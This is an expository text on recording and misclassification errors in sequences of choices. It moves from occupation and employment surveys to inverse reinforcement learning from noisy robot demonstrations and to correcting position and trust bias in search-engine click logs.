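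In Sullivan's model, each man chooses the occupation with the highest utility, which depends on the wage he could earn there and on how much he likes the work. Wages help to reveal errors because the model assumes that the recorded wage always comes from the true job, even when the recorded occupation is wrong. The probability of recording occupation q with wage w is a sum over all the possible true occupations k:

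P(recorded q, wage w) = Σ (probability that k is recorded as q) × P(true k, wage w)

One college graduate in the data is recorded as a professional at 24, a craftsman at 25, and a professional again at 26 and 27. At 25 he earned $11.85 an hour, when the average was $8.53 for craftsmen and $11.19 for professionals. His education, his wage and his occupation in the years before and after suggest that the craft job is a coding error. But such errors are rare. Even in the more error-prone of the two groups that Sullivan distinguishes, the survey records only 2.3% of professionals as craftsmen, and it records 95% of craftsmen correctly. So the record is probably wrong only if a man like him is at least 40 times as likely to be a professional earning that wage as a craftsman earning it.

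The panel has about 11 observations per man, which helps to establish what work each man usually does. But a year wrongly recorded as craft work also credits a man with craft experience he never had. Sullivan handles this by simulating many possible true careers for each man and averaging over them.

A restriction is still necessary to exclude relabelled solutions. In each row of the matrix, the probability of a correct record must exceed the sum of the other entries. With two options, this reduces to the condition that α0 + α1 is below 1. Sullivan did not impose the restriction on the search, but the estimates never violated it.

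Some people may describe their jobs badly year after year, so Sullivan allowed for three groups. One group's records are always right, and the other two each have their own matrix of error rates. Of the model's 421 parameters, 112 are error rates. Sullivan estimated that 38% of the men were in the group without errors and that 9% of all recorded occupations were wrong. Allowing for errors made the model fit far better, raising the log-likelihood by 874.

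In the larger of the two error-prone groups, the survey lists 21% of sales workers as managers but only 1.5% of managers as sales workers, perhaps because "sales manager" counts as a managerial job. Management appears more than twice as common as sales work in the recorded careers, at 11.5% against 5.3%. After correction, the figures are 9.5% and 7.9%. As with the bus and the train, errors that run mostly one way exaggerate the preference for one option over another.

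Ignoring the errors changes the median parameter by 25%, in either direction. Some conclusions about careers change too:

| | Errors ignored | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who remain professionals in their next job spell | 74.7% | 78.5% |
| Sales workers who next become managers | 14.9% | 9.2% |
| Effect of a year as a manager on professional wages | +3.8% | +6.4% |
| Effect of a year as an operative on professional wages | +4.5% | +2.6% |

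False job switches make people look less attached to their occupations than they are. Without the correction, the model understates by 21% how much having been a professional adds to the appeal of staying one. False switches also make unrelated skills look transferable. When a coder wrongly lists a professional as a machine operative for a year, the professional's high wage the next year looks like a reward for factory experience.

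There is no official record of these men's true occupations to confirm the corrections. Sullivan finds it reassuring that 49% of the workers the model identifies as falsely recorded professionals had no college education, compared with 11% of the correctly recorded ones. But the model uses education to identify false records, so the comparison is not independent evidence. A real professional with no college education and low earnings would also look like a recording error.

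To test whether mistakes in the wage data could distort the results, Sullivan added enough random noise to account for about a third of the variation in wages. The average probability of a correct record in the two error-prone groups fell only from 85.5% to 84.9%. This shows that the estimates are robust to random mistakes in wages, but not that the model describes wages and choices correctly.

The estimated error rate of 9% is also well below the rates of disagreement earlier researchers found when they compared workers' answers with employers' records. Mellow and Sider found that 19% of broad occupations differed in the CPS, and Mathiowetz found 24% at a large manufacturing firm. Sullivan suggests that employers' records contain errors too, which would inflate those figures. The model may also miss some errors between occupations with similar workers and pay, where a wrong record looks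 much like a right one.

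## Work histories and robot demonstrations: errors in sequences of choices

One wrong occupation code can create two false job changes, one when the wrong code appears and another when the right one returns. The same can happen in any sequence of choices. Suppose half of all people work and half do not, 90% keep the same status from one year to the next, and a survey flips 5% of its records at random. Two consecutive records agree if the person stayed and both records are right or both are wrong, or if the person switched and exactly one record is wrong:

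recorded persistence = 0.90 × (0.95² + 0.05²) + 0.10 × (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.824

Apparent switching rises from 10% to 17.6%, and the average spell in one status appears to last 5.7 years instead of 10. The yearly totals don't reveal the errors, because the survey still shows 50% of people at work every year.

Economists want to know why people tend to stay in or out of work from year to year. One explanation is habit, called state dependence. A year of work brings skills and contacts that make work more likely the next year. Another is lasting taste, or unobserved heterogeneity, meaning some people are more inclined than others to work every year. The difference matters for policy because a subsidy that draws people into work for one year will have later effects if habit is strong, but not if taste explains everything.

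If only habit matters, the correlation between a person's statuses in two years falls as the years get further apart. In the example, the correlation between true statuses is 0.80 after one year and 0.64 after two. The recorded correlations are 0.65 and 0.52. An analyst who trusts the records will expect the two-year correlation to be 0.65², or 0.42, and may attribute the excess to lasting tastes that do not exist. If only lasting taste matters, the true correlation might be 0.80 regardless of the number of years between records. Errors reduce it to 0.65 throughout, so taste looks weaker than it is. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether habit or taste causes the persistence.

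### Married women's work decisions

Keane and Sauer (2009), in *Classification Error in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that errors in recorded work status could overturn a published result about married women's employment. The result came from a 1999 study by Hyslop, which used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, one of the surveys used in the research on job changes. The sample contains 1,812 women who stayed married throughout and whose husbands worked every year. The paper's tables cover 1979 to 1985, although its introduction says 1981 to 1987. A woman counts as working in a year if she reports any paid hours and any earnings.

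In Hyslop's model, a woman works in year t if

Xβ + γ × (1 if she worked last year, otherwise 0) + a + e(t) > 0

X contains facts such as her children's ages, her husband's earnings and her education. The coefficient γ measures habit, a is her lasting taste or productivity, and e(t) stands for temporary influences such as an illness. These influences can carry over. If a coefficient ρ is 0.7, on average 70% of this year's influence remains next year.

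Hyslop also tested whether a is related to children and to temporary changes in the husband's income. If women who are keener on work have fewer children, some of the difference in work between mothers and other women would exist even if the mothers had no children. Earlier studies had found such a link, but Hyslop could no longer detect it once the model allowed temporary influences to carry over.

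About 91% of women recorded as working one year were recorded as working the next, and 78% of those recorded as not working were again recorded as not working. Among women recorded as working in only one of the first two years, 72% were recorded as working in the third year if the working year was the second, but only 40% if it was the first. Lasting tastes alone cannot explain this gap, because the order of the years would then make no difference.

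Keane and Sauer kept Hyslop's data and model but added a logit for how the survey records employment. The probability that the survey shows a woman as working depends on whether she truly works and, in one version, on what the survey showed the year before. Estimation is complicated because the model depends on last year's true status, but the data contain only the recorded one. Keane and Sauer simulated 1,500 work histories and calculated how likely the actual records would be if each history were true. In an earlier draft, *Implications of Classification Error for the Dynamics of Female Labor Supply* (2007), they explain that this method is possible only because the model allows for errors, since otherwise a simulated history that differed from the records in a single year would be useless.

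They first set both error rates to 0.25% and reproduced Hyslop's results almost exactly, so the simulation method does not explain why the results changed when they estimated the error rates. The table below shows how much of the unexplained variation in work comes from lasting differences between women, and how many of four tests detect a link between those differences and children or income.

| Sources of persistence in the model | Lasting share, errors ignored | Lasting share, errors included | Links found, errors ignored | Links found, errors included |
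|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences only | 80% | 94% | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Also temporary influences that carry over | 55% | 83% | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Also habit | 49% | 78% | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In the fullest model, the habit coefficient fell from 1.04 to 0.73, and ρ went from −0.21 to 0.62. A negative ρ would mean that a bad year tends to be followed by a good one. That would be odd if the bad year were due to illness, but it is a natural result of recording errors. A woman wrongly listed as out of work appears to leave her job and return at once, and a negative ρ helps the model fit the quick return. The estimated effects of children and income on work also grew. For example, the coefficient on having a child under three went from −0.25 to −0.32.

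The error rates behind these changes are small. By the three models' estimates, the survey listed 6.4% to 8.1% of women without work as working, and 0.5% to 1.5% of working women as not working. Keane and Sauer put the overall share of wrong records at 1.3% to 1.8%, but with about 30% of the women out of work, their two rates imply 2.4% to 3.2%. About 13 of every 100 pairs of adjacent years contain a recorded switch. If errors are independent from year to year, the rates in the fullest model imply that about 5 of those 13 switches never happened.

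Errors can also repeat. In the model without habit, the survey listed 6.4% of non-working women as working if it had listed them as not working the year before, but 25% if it had listed them as working. Repeated errors hide real switches and can look like habit. Keane and Sauer suggest using last year's number of children to tell the two apart. If habit is strong, that number affects this year's work when it changed whether the woman really worked last year. If only the errors persist, it should not improve a prediction based on last year's record. But this test works cleanly only if women have no lasting tastes for work, since a woman who worked despite having small children probably has a strong one. In practice, telling habit from repeated errors also depends on the assumed form of the model.

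No outside records confirm the error rates. They resemble the rates that Poterba and Summers obtained from re-interviews, but those rates concern a single week rather than a whole year. Adding errors raised the log-likelihood of the fullest model by 32, which is strong evidence that Hyslop's model was missing something. Part of what was missing could be real one-year breaks, which look the same as errors in a work history. The model distinguishes the two mainly by whom they affect, since temporary influences tend to change the status of women who were close to indifferent, while errors can affect anyone.

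### Inverse reinforcement learning as a dynamic choice model

In Hyslop's model, the past affects the present. People also choose with the future in mind, as when a driver takes a slow side street to reach a fast road. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from sequences of such choices. Its data, called demonstrations, consist of states (where the person was) and actions (what the person did). In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, which inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

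The usual model gives each action in each state a value Q, which adds the immediate reward r to the expected value V of the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × expected V(next state)

The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, says how much the future counts. The person then chooses action a with probability

P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. Better actions are more probable but not certain. This is the multinomial logit with Q in place of utility. If β is zero, Q is just the immediate reward, and the model becomes the ordinary logit, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* points out.

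Economists call this a dynamic discrete choice model. They derive it as a random utility model, by adding an unseen part with a Gumbel distribution to the reward of every action. Machine learning researchers often derive it from a preference for unpredictability itself, measured by the entropy of the person's actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through the algebra that connects the two. Rawat and Rust see little economic reason why people should value unpredictability for its own sake, but both accounts predict the same actions, so the demonstrations cannot settle the matter. In both, the value of a state is

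V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

### How a wrongly recorded action changes the inferred reward

The log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their Q values, so flipped records shrink the estimate of this difference just as they shrink the estimate of a difference in utility. But a Q value also includes the value of later states, which the analyst infers from later actions. An error in recording the action at one state can therefore distort the inferred reward at another.

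Suppose a worker demonstrates a repair. At the first step, she can fetch a special tool or stop. If she fetches it, she can then use it or put it down. Stopping and putting the tool down each have a reward of zero, and β is 1. She fetches the tool 90% of the time and, once she has it, uses it 99% of the time. In the second column below, 10% of the second-step records are flipped, and all the first-step records are correct.

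| | Correct log | 10% of second-step records flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded share using the tool | 99% | 89% |
| Inferred reward for using it | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| Inferred value of having it | 4.61 | 2.23 |
| Recorded share fetching it | 90% | 90% |
| Inferred reward for fetching it | −2.41 | −0.03 |

The worker strongly dislikes the walk to the tool store but puts up with it because the tool is useful. The faulty log makes the tool look less useful, so the analyst concludes that she hardly minds the walk. The analyst then mispredicts her behaviour in a new situation. If using another tool had a known reward of 1, she would fetch it 25% of the time, but the analyst would predict 78% from the inferred rewards.

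The calculation depends on knowing that two of the rewards are zero. Rawat and Rust explain that without such information, even a perfect log does not identify the rewards. Subtracting 1 from the reward for fetching and adding 1 to the rewards for both second-step actions would leave every probability the same. The original and altered rewards would no longer give the same probabilities if the environment changed, for example if a colleague sometimes handed her the tool. Watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can therefore identify the rewards up to a constant.

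Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved a more pessimistic result. For a broad class of models that includes the one above, two rewards can predict almost identical behaviour and still rank courses of action very differently. Arbitrarily small errors in the action probabilities can therefore lead to a large error in the inferred reward. This worst-case result covers people who are almost indifferent, whose behaviour would barely change if every reward were reversed, and is less informative about people with strong preferences. Skalse and Abate also found that misjudging how random a person's choices are does not change the inferred ranking. A flip rate differs from this kind of randomness, however, because it compresses strong preferences more than mild ones.

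The interpretation of a long sequence can also depend on a single record. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. If the log is wrong about the last day, it contains no sign of the goal.

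### Demonstrations seen through faulty sensors

A robot that learns by watching a person has to infer each action from camera images or sound. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, studied a robot that must learn another robot's patrol route and reach a goal without being seen. The learner hides in a room and mostly hears the patroller through a microphone. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so the learner can roughly estimate the patroller's position and direction.

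Their observation model, the counterpart of a misclassification matrix, gives the probability of each sound for every combination of state and action. They supply this model in advance, and the algorithm learns only the reward. It uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. In the first, it calculates how probable each route is, given the sounds and its current estimate of the reward. There are too many routes to list, so it samples them. It then uses these probabilities to calculate how often the patroller probably moved forward or turned around. In the second step, it adjusts the reward until the predicted behavior matches those frequencies.

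Shahryari and Doshi compared this with a simpler method that picks the most likely state and action at each moment separately. In tests with real robots, the intruder reached the goal unseen in 7 of 10 runs with the full method, 4 of 10 with the simpler one, and 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time. Ten runs are too few to show that the full method beats the simpler one, but the full method also did better in simulations, especially with loud background noise.

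Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, added demonstrations that are partly hidden from view. Their robot arm learned to sort onions by watching a person pick them up, inspect them, and put blemished ones in a bin and good ones back on a conveyor belt. The software sometimes mistook a good onion for a blemished one or misjudged where the hand was, and people walking past sometimes blocked the camera. The probability of what the camera saw is a sum over all the paths the person might have taken:

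P(observations) = Σ over paths [ P(first state) × product over steps of P(action | state) × P(next state | state, action) × P(observation | state, action) ]

The last factor is the observation model. For a blocked frame, the method sums over the possible states and actions instead of guessing one. With 144 states and five actions, three steps allow about 370 million combinations, so a search first discards most of those that do not fit the visible frames. The algorithm then starts with random reward weights, works out how a person with those rewards would behave, and adjusts the weights to make the observations more probable, while favouring weights that seemed plausible beforehand. It repeats these steps until the weights settle.

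The sensor's error rate was again an input, which Suresh and Doshi measured at about 30% rather than estimating it together with the reward. They recorded 12 demonstrations, with an average of four hidden states in each, and then had the robot sort 50 artificial onions.

| | New method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Good onions put in the bin | 2 | 10 |
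| Good onions left on the conveyor | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onions left on the conveyor | 7 | 9 |

The new method sorted 41 of the 50 onions correctly, compared with 31 for the earlier one. Of the onions it put in the bin, 92% were blemished, compared with 62% for the earlier method. But Suresh and Doshi gave both methods the same observation model, so the comparison shows that the new algorithm uses the model better and doesn't measure how much the model itself helps. The two batches also contained different numbers of blemished onions (30 and 25), and the robot's own camera may have caused some of the sorting mistakes.

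Like the guessed matrix for unemployment, a fixed error rate that is too high can imply shares that no reward could produce. A second view of the same action could provide a check. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, a 2021 paper on another onion-sorting robot, a mirror behind the observed robot let the learner see its actions when something blocked the direct view.

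### When the sequence exposes an error

Positions can reveal wrongly recorded actions. Suppose a driver turns left at a junction 70% of the time, the log records the wrong turn 10% of the time, and the next position lies on the side of the actual turn 95% of the time. The log says "left", but the next position lies to the right. There are two explanations:

turned left, correctly logged, position misleading: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.0315

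turned right, wrongly logged, position correct: 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.0285

The second accounts for 0.0285 of a total of 0.06, so the chance that the log is wrong is 47.5%. Without the position, the chance would be 4.5%, and if the position had also been on the left, it would be 0.25%. If a turn always led to the matching side and the positions were always right, the contradiction would prove that the log was wrong. The algorithms for patrols and onions make this kind of calculation for whole paths.

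The answer also depends on the driver's preferences. If she turned left 95% of the time, the chance of an error would be only 10%, because she would rarely turn right. An algorithm that starts with a wrong estimate of her preferences may therefore treat real choices as errors, or errors as real choices.

Sometimes the positions alone are enough to infer how often people made each choice. Hu and Xin (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices*, studied how hard US state governors worked, which no dataset records. The position, or state variable, was state spending per person. From the same starting level, spending changes differently depending on the year of the governor's term. If effort always has the same effect on spending, these differences must come from changes in how many governors make an effort. Hu and Xin estimated that the probability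 of shirking was 31% higher in the last period of a term than in the first year. The method needs something that changes the choices but not their effects (here, the time left in office), and it assumes that effort shifts average spending without changing the random variation around it.

Without logged positions, the analyst loses this check and may also assign later actions to the wrong places. Suppose an analyst reconstructs a route by adding up 20 logged moves, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 36%. After a wrongly logged move, every later choice appears to come from a different junction, with different options and consequences, until another error happens to cancel the first.

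The log may also leave out something the person could see. A doctor who withholds a standard drug because the patient mentions an allergy will seem to have made a poor choice if the record omits the allergy. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions look optimal. A small change suggests that missing information is a plausible explanation, but does not prove that anything was missing. Even a complete record of the facts would not explain the choices of people who act on false beliefs.

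### Wrong records of the available options

A log can record every choice correctly and still be wrong about which alternatives were available. Suppose 80% of shoppers prefer a cheap brand to an expensive one, but the cheap brand is sold out on 40% of visits, and everyone then buys the expensive one. The cheap brand's share of purchases is 0.60 × 80%, or 48%. If the log lists both brands as available on every visit, the analyst will conclude that a slight majority of shoppers prefer the expensive one. The equation is the same as for recording errors with α0 = 0 and α1 = 40%.

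In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) tested such mistakes in simulated grids, where a person demonstrates a route and a robot infers how much the person dislikes lava and long journeys. They varied which routes were available and which the robot assumed were available. They measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the person's real options.

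The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, because the robot often chose the same route anyway. When the best route was in both the person's real set of options and the robot's assumed set, average regret was 0.04 if the robot assumed too few options and −0.04 if it assumed too many. When the robot wrongly assumed that the best route was available, average regret was 0.23 if its set included all the person's real options and 2.06 if it left some out. In the worst case, the regret was 24.7.

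The largest losses can occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In one example, all the real routes were long and crossed lava, and the person chose the least bad one. The robot wrongly assumed that shorter routes with less lava were available, so it concluded that the person liked lava and long journeys. The robot could have detected its mistake if the person had chosen a route outside the assumed set, just as an impossible position reveals a wrongly recorded turn in a log.

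Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options may be safer than assuming too few. Their evidence comes mostly from randomly chosen sets of routes, which they acknowledge are unrealistic. The advice would not have helped the analyst in the shop, who mistakenly included a brand that had sold out.

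## Clicks on search results: errors that depend on position

Someone who never looks at the fifth search result can't click it, just as a shopper can't buy a sold-out brand, so the missing click is weak evidence that she didn't want it. People click the top results partly because they trust the search engine to put the best ones first, so even useless pages get clicks there. An engine that learns from raw clicks will therefore tend to overestimate how much people like the results it already ranks highest.

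The log records clicks accurately, but clicks are an imperfect record of what people wanted. In this section, a recorded 1 is a click, and a true 1 means that the searcher would want the result after examining it properly. A result's relevance is the probability of a true 1. Strictly speaking, an unseen result is an unavailable option and a click made on trust is a misperception, but both lead to the same equation as recording errors.

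### The trust-bias model

The position-based model, a common model of clicks, assumes that people click a result if they see it and it is relevant. The probability of a click is then the chance that people look at that position multiplied by the result's relevance. This allows for missed clicks but not mistaken ones. However, an eye-tracking study found that people who had looked at two equally relevant results clicked the higher one more often. *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) added this effect, called trust bias, to the model.

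Let e(k) be the chance that people look at position k. After looking, they click a relevant result with probability p(k) and an irrelevant one with probability n(k). Then

P(click) = e(k) × [p(k) × relevance + n(k) × (1 − relevance)]

P(click) = e(k)n(k) + e(k)[p(k) − n(k)] × relevance

The second line is a constant plus a slope times relevance. It is the central equation with error rates that depend on position, where α0 is e(k)n(k), α1 is 1 − e(k)p(k), and the slope is 1 − α0 − α1. If people never click irrelevant results, the constant is zero and the equation reduces to the position-based model. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2024) points out that the equation also covers results the engine never shows, for which the constant and the slope are both zero.

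Suppose everybody looks at the first position and half look at the third. After looking, they click 90% of relevant results in either position, but they click 30% of irrelevant results in the first position and 10% in the third. At the first position, α0 is 30% and α1 is 10%, so the slope is 0.60. At the third, α0 is 5% and α1 is 55%, so the slope is 0.40. The main error is clicks on irrelevant results at the first position and missing clicks on relevant results at the third.

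Agarwal and colleagues fitted the model to search logs from Gmail, Google Drive and a group of especially active Gmail users. They estimated the probabilities for each position by expectation-maximization, the method that the patrol-watching robot used to learn from sounds. Allowing for trust bias improved the log-likelihood on a later week of data by 3% to 5%. Once people had looked at a relevant result, they were about equally likely to click it in any of the five positions, but they clicked irrelevant results much more often near the top.

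The trust model also implied that people look at lower results more often than the position-based model suggests. This is expected because a model without trust attributes every extra click at the top to extra attention. However, each query in these logs has exactly one click, so a good first result takes clicks away from the second. Both models treat each result separately, so they may attribute some of these lost clicks to inattention.

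### Why reweighting clicks fails

The usual correction, inverse propensity scoring, divides each click by the chance that people looked at its position. If half the people look at the third position, each click there counts double. This gives the right relevance on average in the position-based model. But when the constant is above zero, a result that nobody wants still gets some clicks, and multiplying them by a positive weight can't bring its estimated relevance down to zero.

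Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved that reweighting fails for this reason, and proposed an affine correction that also subtracts the constant:

relevance = (click rate − constant) / slope

This is the same calculation that recovers a true probability when both error rates are known. Agarwal and colleagues had instead only changed the weight of each click, multiplying each reweighted click by p(k) / [p(k) + n(k)], the chance that a click is on a relevant result if half of all results are relevant. The table applies all three corrections to four results for the same query, using the error rates above. The search engine showed these results on different days, each in one position.

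| Result | Position | True relevance | Click rate | Divided by chance of being seen | Also weighted for trust | Affine correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 40% | 54% | 54% | 41% | 40% |
| B | Third | 50% | 25% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| C | First | 0% | 30% | 30% | 23% | 0% |
| D | Third | 10% | 9% | 18% | 16% | 10% |

Dividing by the chance of being seen ranks A above B and C above D, and both orders are wrong. The trust weight corrects the first mistake but still ranks C, which nobody wants, above D.

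Reweighting would preserve the order if the constant were the same fraction of the slope at every position, but here the fraction is 0.5 at the first position and 0.125 at the third. The fraction is the same everywhere when the chances of clicking relevant and irrelevant results after looking at them don't depend on position. This is consistent with an earlier result, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, that inverse propensity scoring tolerates constant noise.

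The affine correction makes the estimates noisier when people seldom look at a position. If the engine has shown B in the third position only 20 times, the estimate of 50% for B's relevance has a standard error of 24 percentage points. *Approximated Doubly Robust Search Relevance Estimation* (2022) lists two practical weaknesses of the method: it is inaccurate for rare queries, and nobody knows the true slopes and constants.

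### Moving a result to another position

An engine can learn about the slopes and constants by showing the same result in different positions, which changes the error rates but not what people want. Lewbel's theorem instead relies on a variable that changes preferences but not error rates.

Suppose the engine shows A and B in both the first and third positions. People click A 54% of the time in the first position and 21% in the third, and they click B 60% and 25% of the time. B gets more clicks in both positions, so it is more relevant if the slopes are positive. On a graph of third-position click rates against first-position ones, all results should lie on a straight line whose slope is the third position's slope divided by the first's, here 0.40/0.60. Two results determine the line, and a third can test the model by showing whether it falls on that line.

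But a line supplies only two numbers, and there are four unknowns, a slope and a constant for each position. To see what remains open, replace every relevance R by m + hR, where h is positive. Then divide every slope by h, and subtract m/h times the old slope from every constant. The new click probability is

constant − (m/h) × slope + (slope/h) × (m + hR) = constant + slope × R

This is the same as before, so no number of clicks can reveal m or h. The columns below imply exactly the same click rates for A and B in both positions.

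| | True values | Lower relevance | Higher relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of A | 40% | 10% | 84% |
| Relevance of B | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| First position, constant | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.225 |
| First position, slope | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Third position, constant | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Third position, slope | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

B is ahead of A in every column, so the engine can rank the two results correctly, but it has no way to determine whether most people want either of them. This would matter if the engine had to choose whether to show any result at all or ask the person to rephrase the query.

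Vardasbi and colleagues ran tests with simulated clicks on real search datasets. The estimated slopes varied with a technical setting of the estimation method, but the rankings remained good, as one would expect if only the common scale of the slopes is uncertain.

Relevance must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the possible values of m and h. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) specifies that each constant, each slope and the sum of the two must also lie in that range. If the log also contained a result that nobody wants and one that everybody wants, A's relevance would have to be between 34% and 47%. If the analyst knew that people never click irrelevant results, m would be zero and only the scale would be unknown. The data would then show that B is 25% more relevant than A.

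Many companies, including Airbnb and YouTube, have used a different model, the two-tower model, which seems to recover more about preferences. It has one neural network for relevance and another for position, and adds their outputs to get the log-odds of a click. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) show in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that if enough results move between positions, everything is identified except a common additive constant, including differences in log-odds and therefore the strength of preferences.

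The extra information comes from the assumed form of the model. In the example, moving from the first position to the third lowers the log-odds of a click by 1.49 for A and 1.50 for B, so a two-tower model would fit both almost perfectly. But it would estimate that their relevance differs by about 0.24 in log-odds, when the true difference is 0.41. As with job changes, the evidence that separates the models is in the tails. The log-odds for the result that nobody wants fall by 2.10, which a two-tower model could not match while also fitting A and B.

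### Results that never share a position

Suppose the engine swaps some results between positions 1 and 2, and others between positions 3 and 4, but never moves a result from one pair of positions to the other. In the position-based model, halving the relevance of every result shown at positions 3 and 4 and doubling the chance that people look at those positions would leave all click rates unchanged, as long as no probability exceeded 1. So the engine can rank results within each pair of positions from clicks, but can't compare results across the pairs.

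Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, gave an early example of a click model that fits the data perfectly but gets relevance wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, then found the exact condition for avoiding this in the position-based model. The condition uses a graph with a node for each position and an edge between two positions if at least one result has appeared in both. Relevance is identified up to a common scale if and only if a path connects every pair of positions.

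This is because a result shown in two positions has the same relevance in both. If an alternative explanation of the clicks doubles that relevance, it must halve the attention paid to both positions. The same factor then applies to every other position linked to these through shared results, so the attention paid to each position is determined except for one common scale factor. Linking ten positions takes only nine links, and most results can stay in one position.

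Chen and colleagues leave trust bias to future work. It would give each position a constant as well as a slope, and one point does not determine a line, so linking two positions directly would require at least two shared results that differ in relevance.

They tested the condition on simulated logs with known relevance. In one test, the positions formed two disconnected groups. The table shows the correlation between true and estimated relevance for three standard correction methods, averaged over ten runs.

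| Method | Disconnected log | After one swap between the groups | After merging two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual learning algorithm | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| Regression-based expectation-maximization | 0.580 | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| Two-tower model | 0.830 | 1.000 | 0.975 |

A model that ignored position bias scored 0.521. All three methods predicted the clicks in the disconnected log almost perfectly, so checking their fit would not have revealed the problem. More clicks did not help, but a single well-chosen swap nearly eliminated the errors. Merging means assuming that people pay equal attention to two positions, one from each group. It requires no new data, but it introduces a small error if the assumption is wrong.

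Real logs can fail the condition too. Chen and colleagues checked TianGong-ST, a large public dataset of web searches. Attention may depend on a result's type as well as its position, and the data contained 20,704 combinations of the two, which split into 2,900 disconnected groups. A more detailed description of what affects attention can therefore make relevance impossible to recover, even if every detail is correct.

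The same happened with simulated clicks on two other search datasets. Both were connected when only position mattered, but randomly assigning each result one of 20 contexts disconnected one dataset, and using 200 contexts disconnected the other. With 5,000 contexts, merging raised a standard ranking score (on a scale of 0 to 1) from 0.741 to 0.745 on the first dataset tested and from 0.682 to 0.684 on the second. The gains were much smaller than those in the fully simulated test.

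Engines can sometimes do without swaps. Hager and colleagues proved that similar results in different positions can link those positions if the model must give similar results similar relevance. Two nearly identical recipes, one in first place and one in third, could serve almost as well as a single recipe that moves between those places. But the more features a model uses to describe results, the fewer results count as similar. Using fewer features makes relevance easier to separate from position but harder to describe accurately.

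### Corrections in large search engines

Agarwal and colleagues tested their trust weight on live Gmail searches, with about 100 million queries for each method. The baseline was inverse propensity scoring, with attention estimated by randomly swapping neighbouring results. The trust weight raised the share of searches with a click by 0.33%, with a margin of error of 0.28 points. A position-based model estimated from ordinary logs raised it by 0.26%, with a margin of 0.40. The trust weight therefore beat the baseline, but the test does not show that allowing for trust is better than estimating the position-based model from ordinary logs.

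Results from Baidu, the Chinese search engine, are more disappointing. Its public dataset contains both click logs and experts' judgements of relevance. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) found that the standard corrections brought no clear improvement in ranking. By the experts' judgements, every model trained on clicks did worse than BM25, an old formula based on matching keywords, even when the model received the BM25 score as an input.

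This is strong evidence against assuming that a correction will work because it worked in simulations. It is weaker evidence that the corrections fail to recover what searchers want, because an expert may judge a page by how well it matches the query, while a searcher may prefer a livelier page that matches less well. The dataset doesn't record what each searcher would have chosen after a proper look at every result.

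Two-tower models have also done worse when they learned from clicks collected by better search engines. Hager and colleagues studied this using a million simulated search sessions based on data from Bing. If the positions were linked and the model described behaviour correctly, the quality of the engine that collected the clicks made no difference.

The engine did matter when the model was wrong in a way related to position. For example, if an engine promotes certain results using information that the model lacks, the model attributes some of their extra clicks to position. Placing the best results at the bottom caused as much bias as placing them at the top, so the problem is uneven placement rather than good ranking. Giving more weight to results in positions where they rarely appear removed the part of the bias that came from uneven placement, but not the rest. This weighting had no effect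 when the engine always showed results in the same order.

Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2025), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems*, first predict where the engine will place each result, then use the difference between the actual and predicted positions to correct the click model. Their method beat earlier corrections on benchmark and industrial data. It should work best when those differences are accidental. If they reflect information about relevance that only the engine has, the correction won't separate the effect of relevance from that of position.

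Most corrections give a single estimate for each result, even when many other values would fit the clicks equally well. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) instead estimate a range of plausible values for both relevance and attention. In their experiments, the ranges reflected uncertainty about new data. But they acknowledge that their objective is highest when each range shrinks to a single point, so a narrow range does not guarantee that the clicks rule out other values.

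Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, questions whether favouring high positions is an error. In Ma's model, people know that the engine puts promising results first. They inspect results one at a time, which takes effort, and stop when the best one so far is clearly better than they expect the rest to be, or when the page looks too poor to continue. So how far someone reads is evidence about the results they have already seen. On the Baidu logs, a ranker trained on this evidence produced rankings that matched the experts' judgments better than those of comparable rankers trained on clicks.

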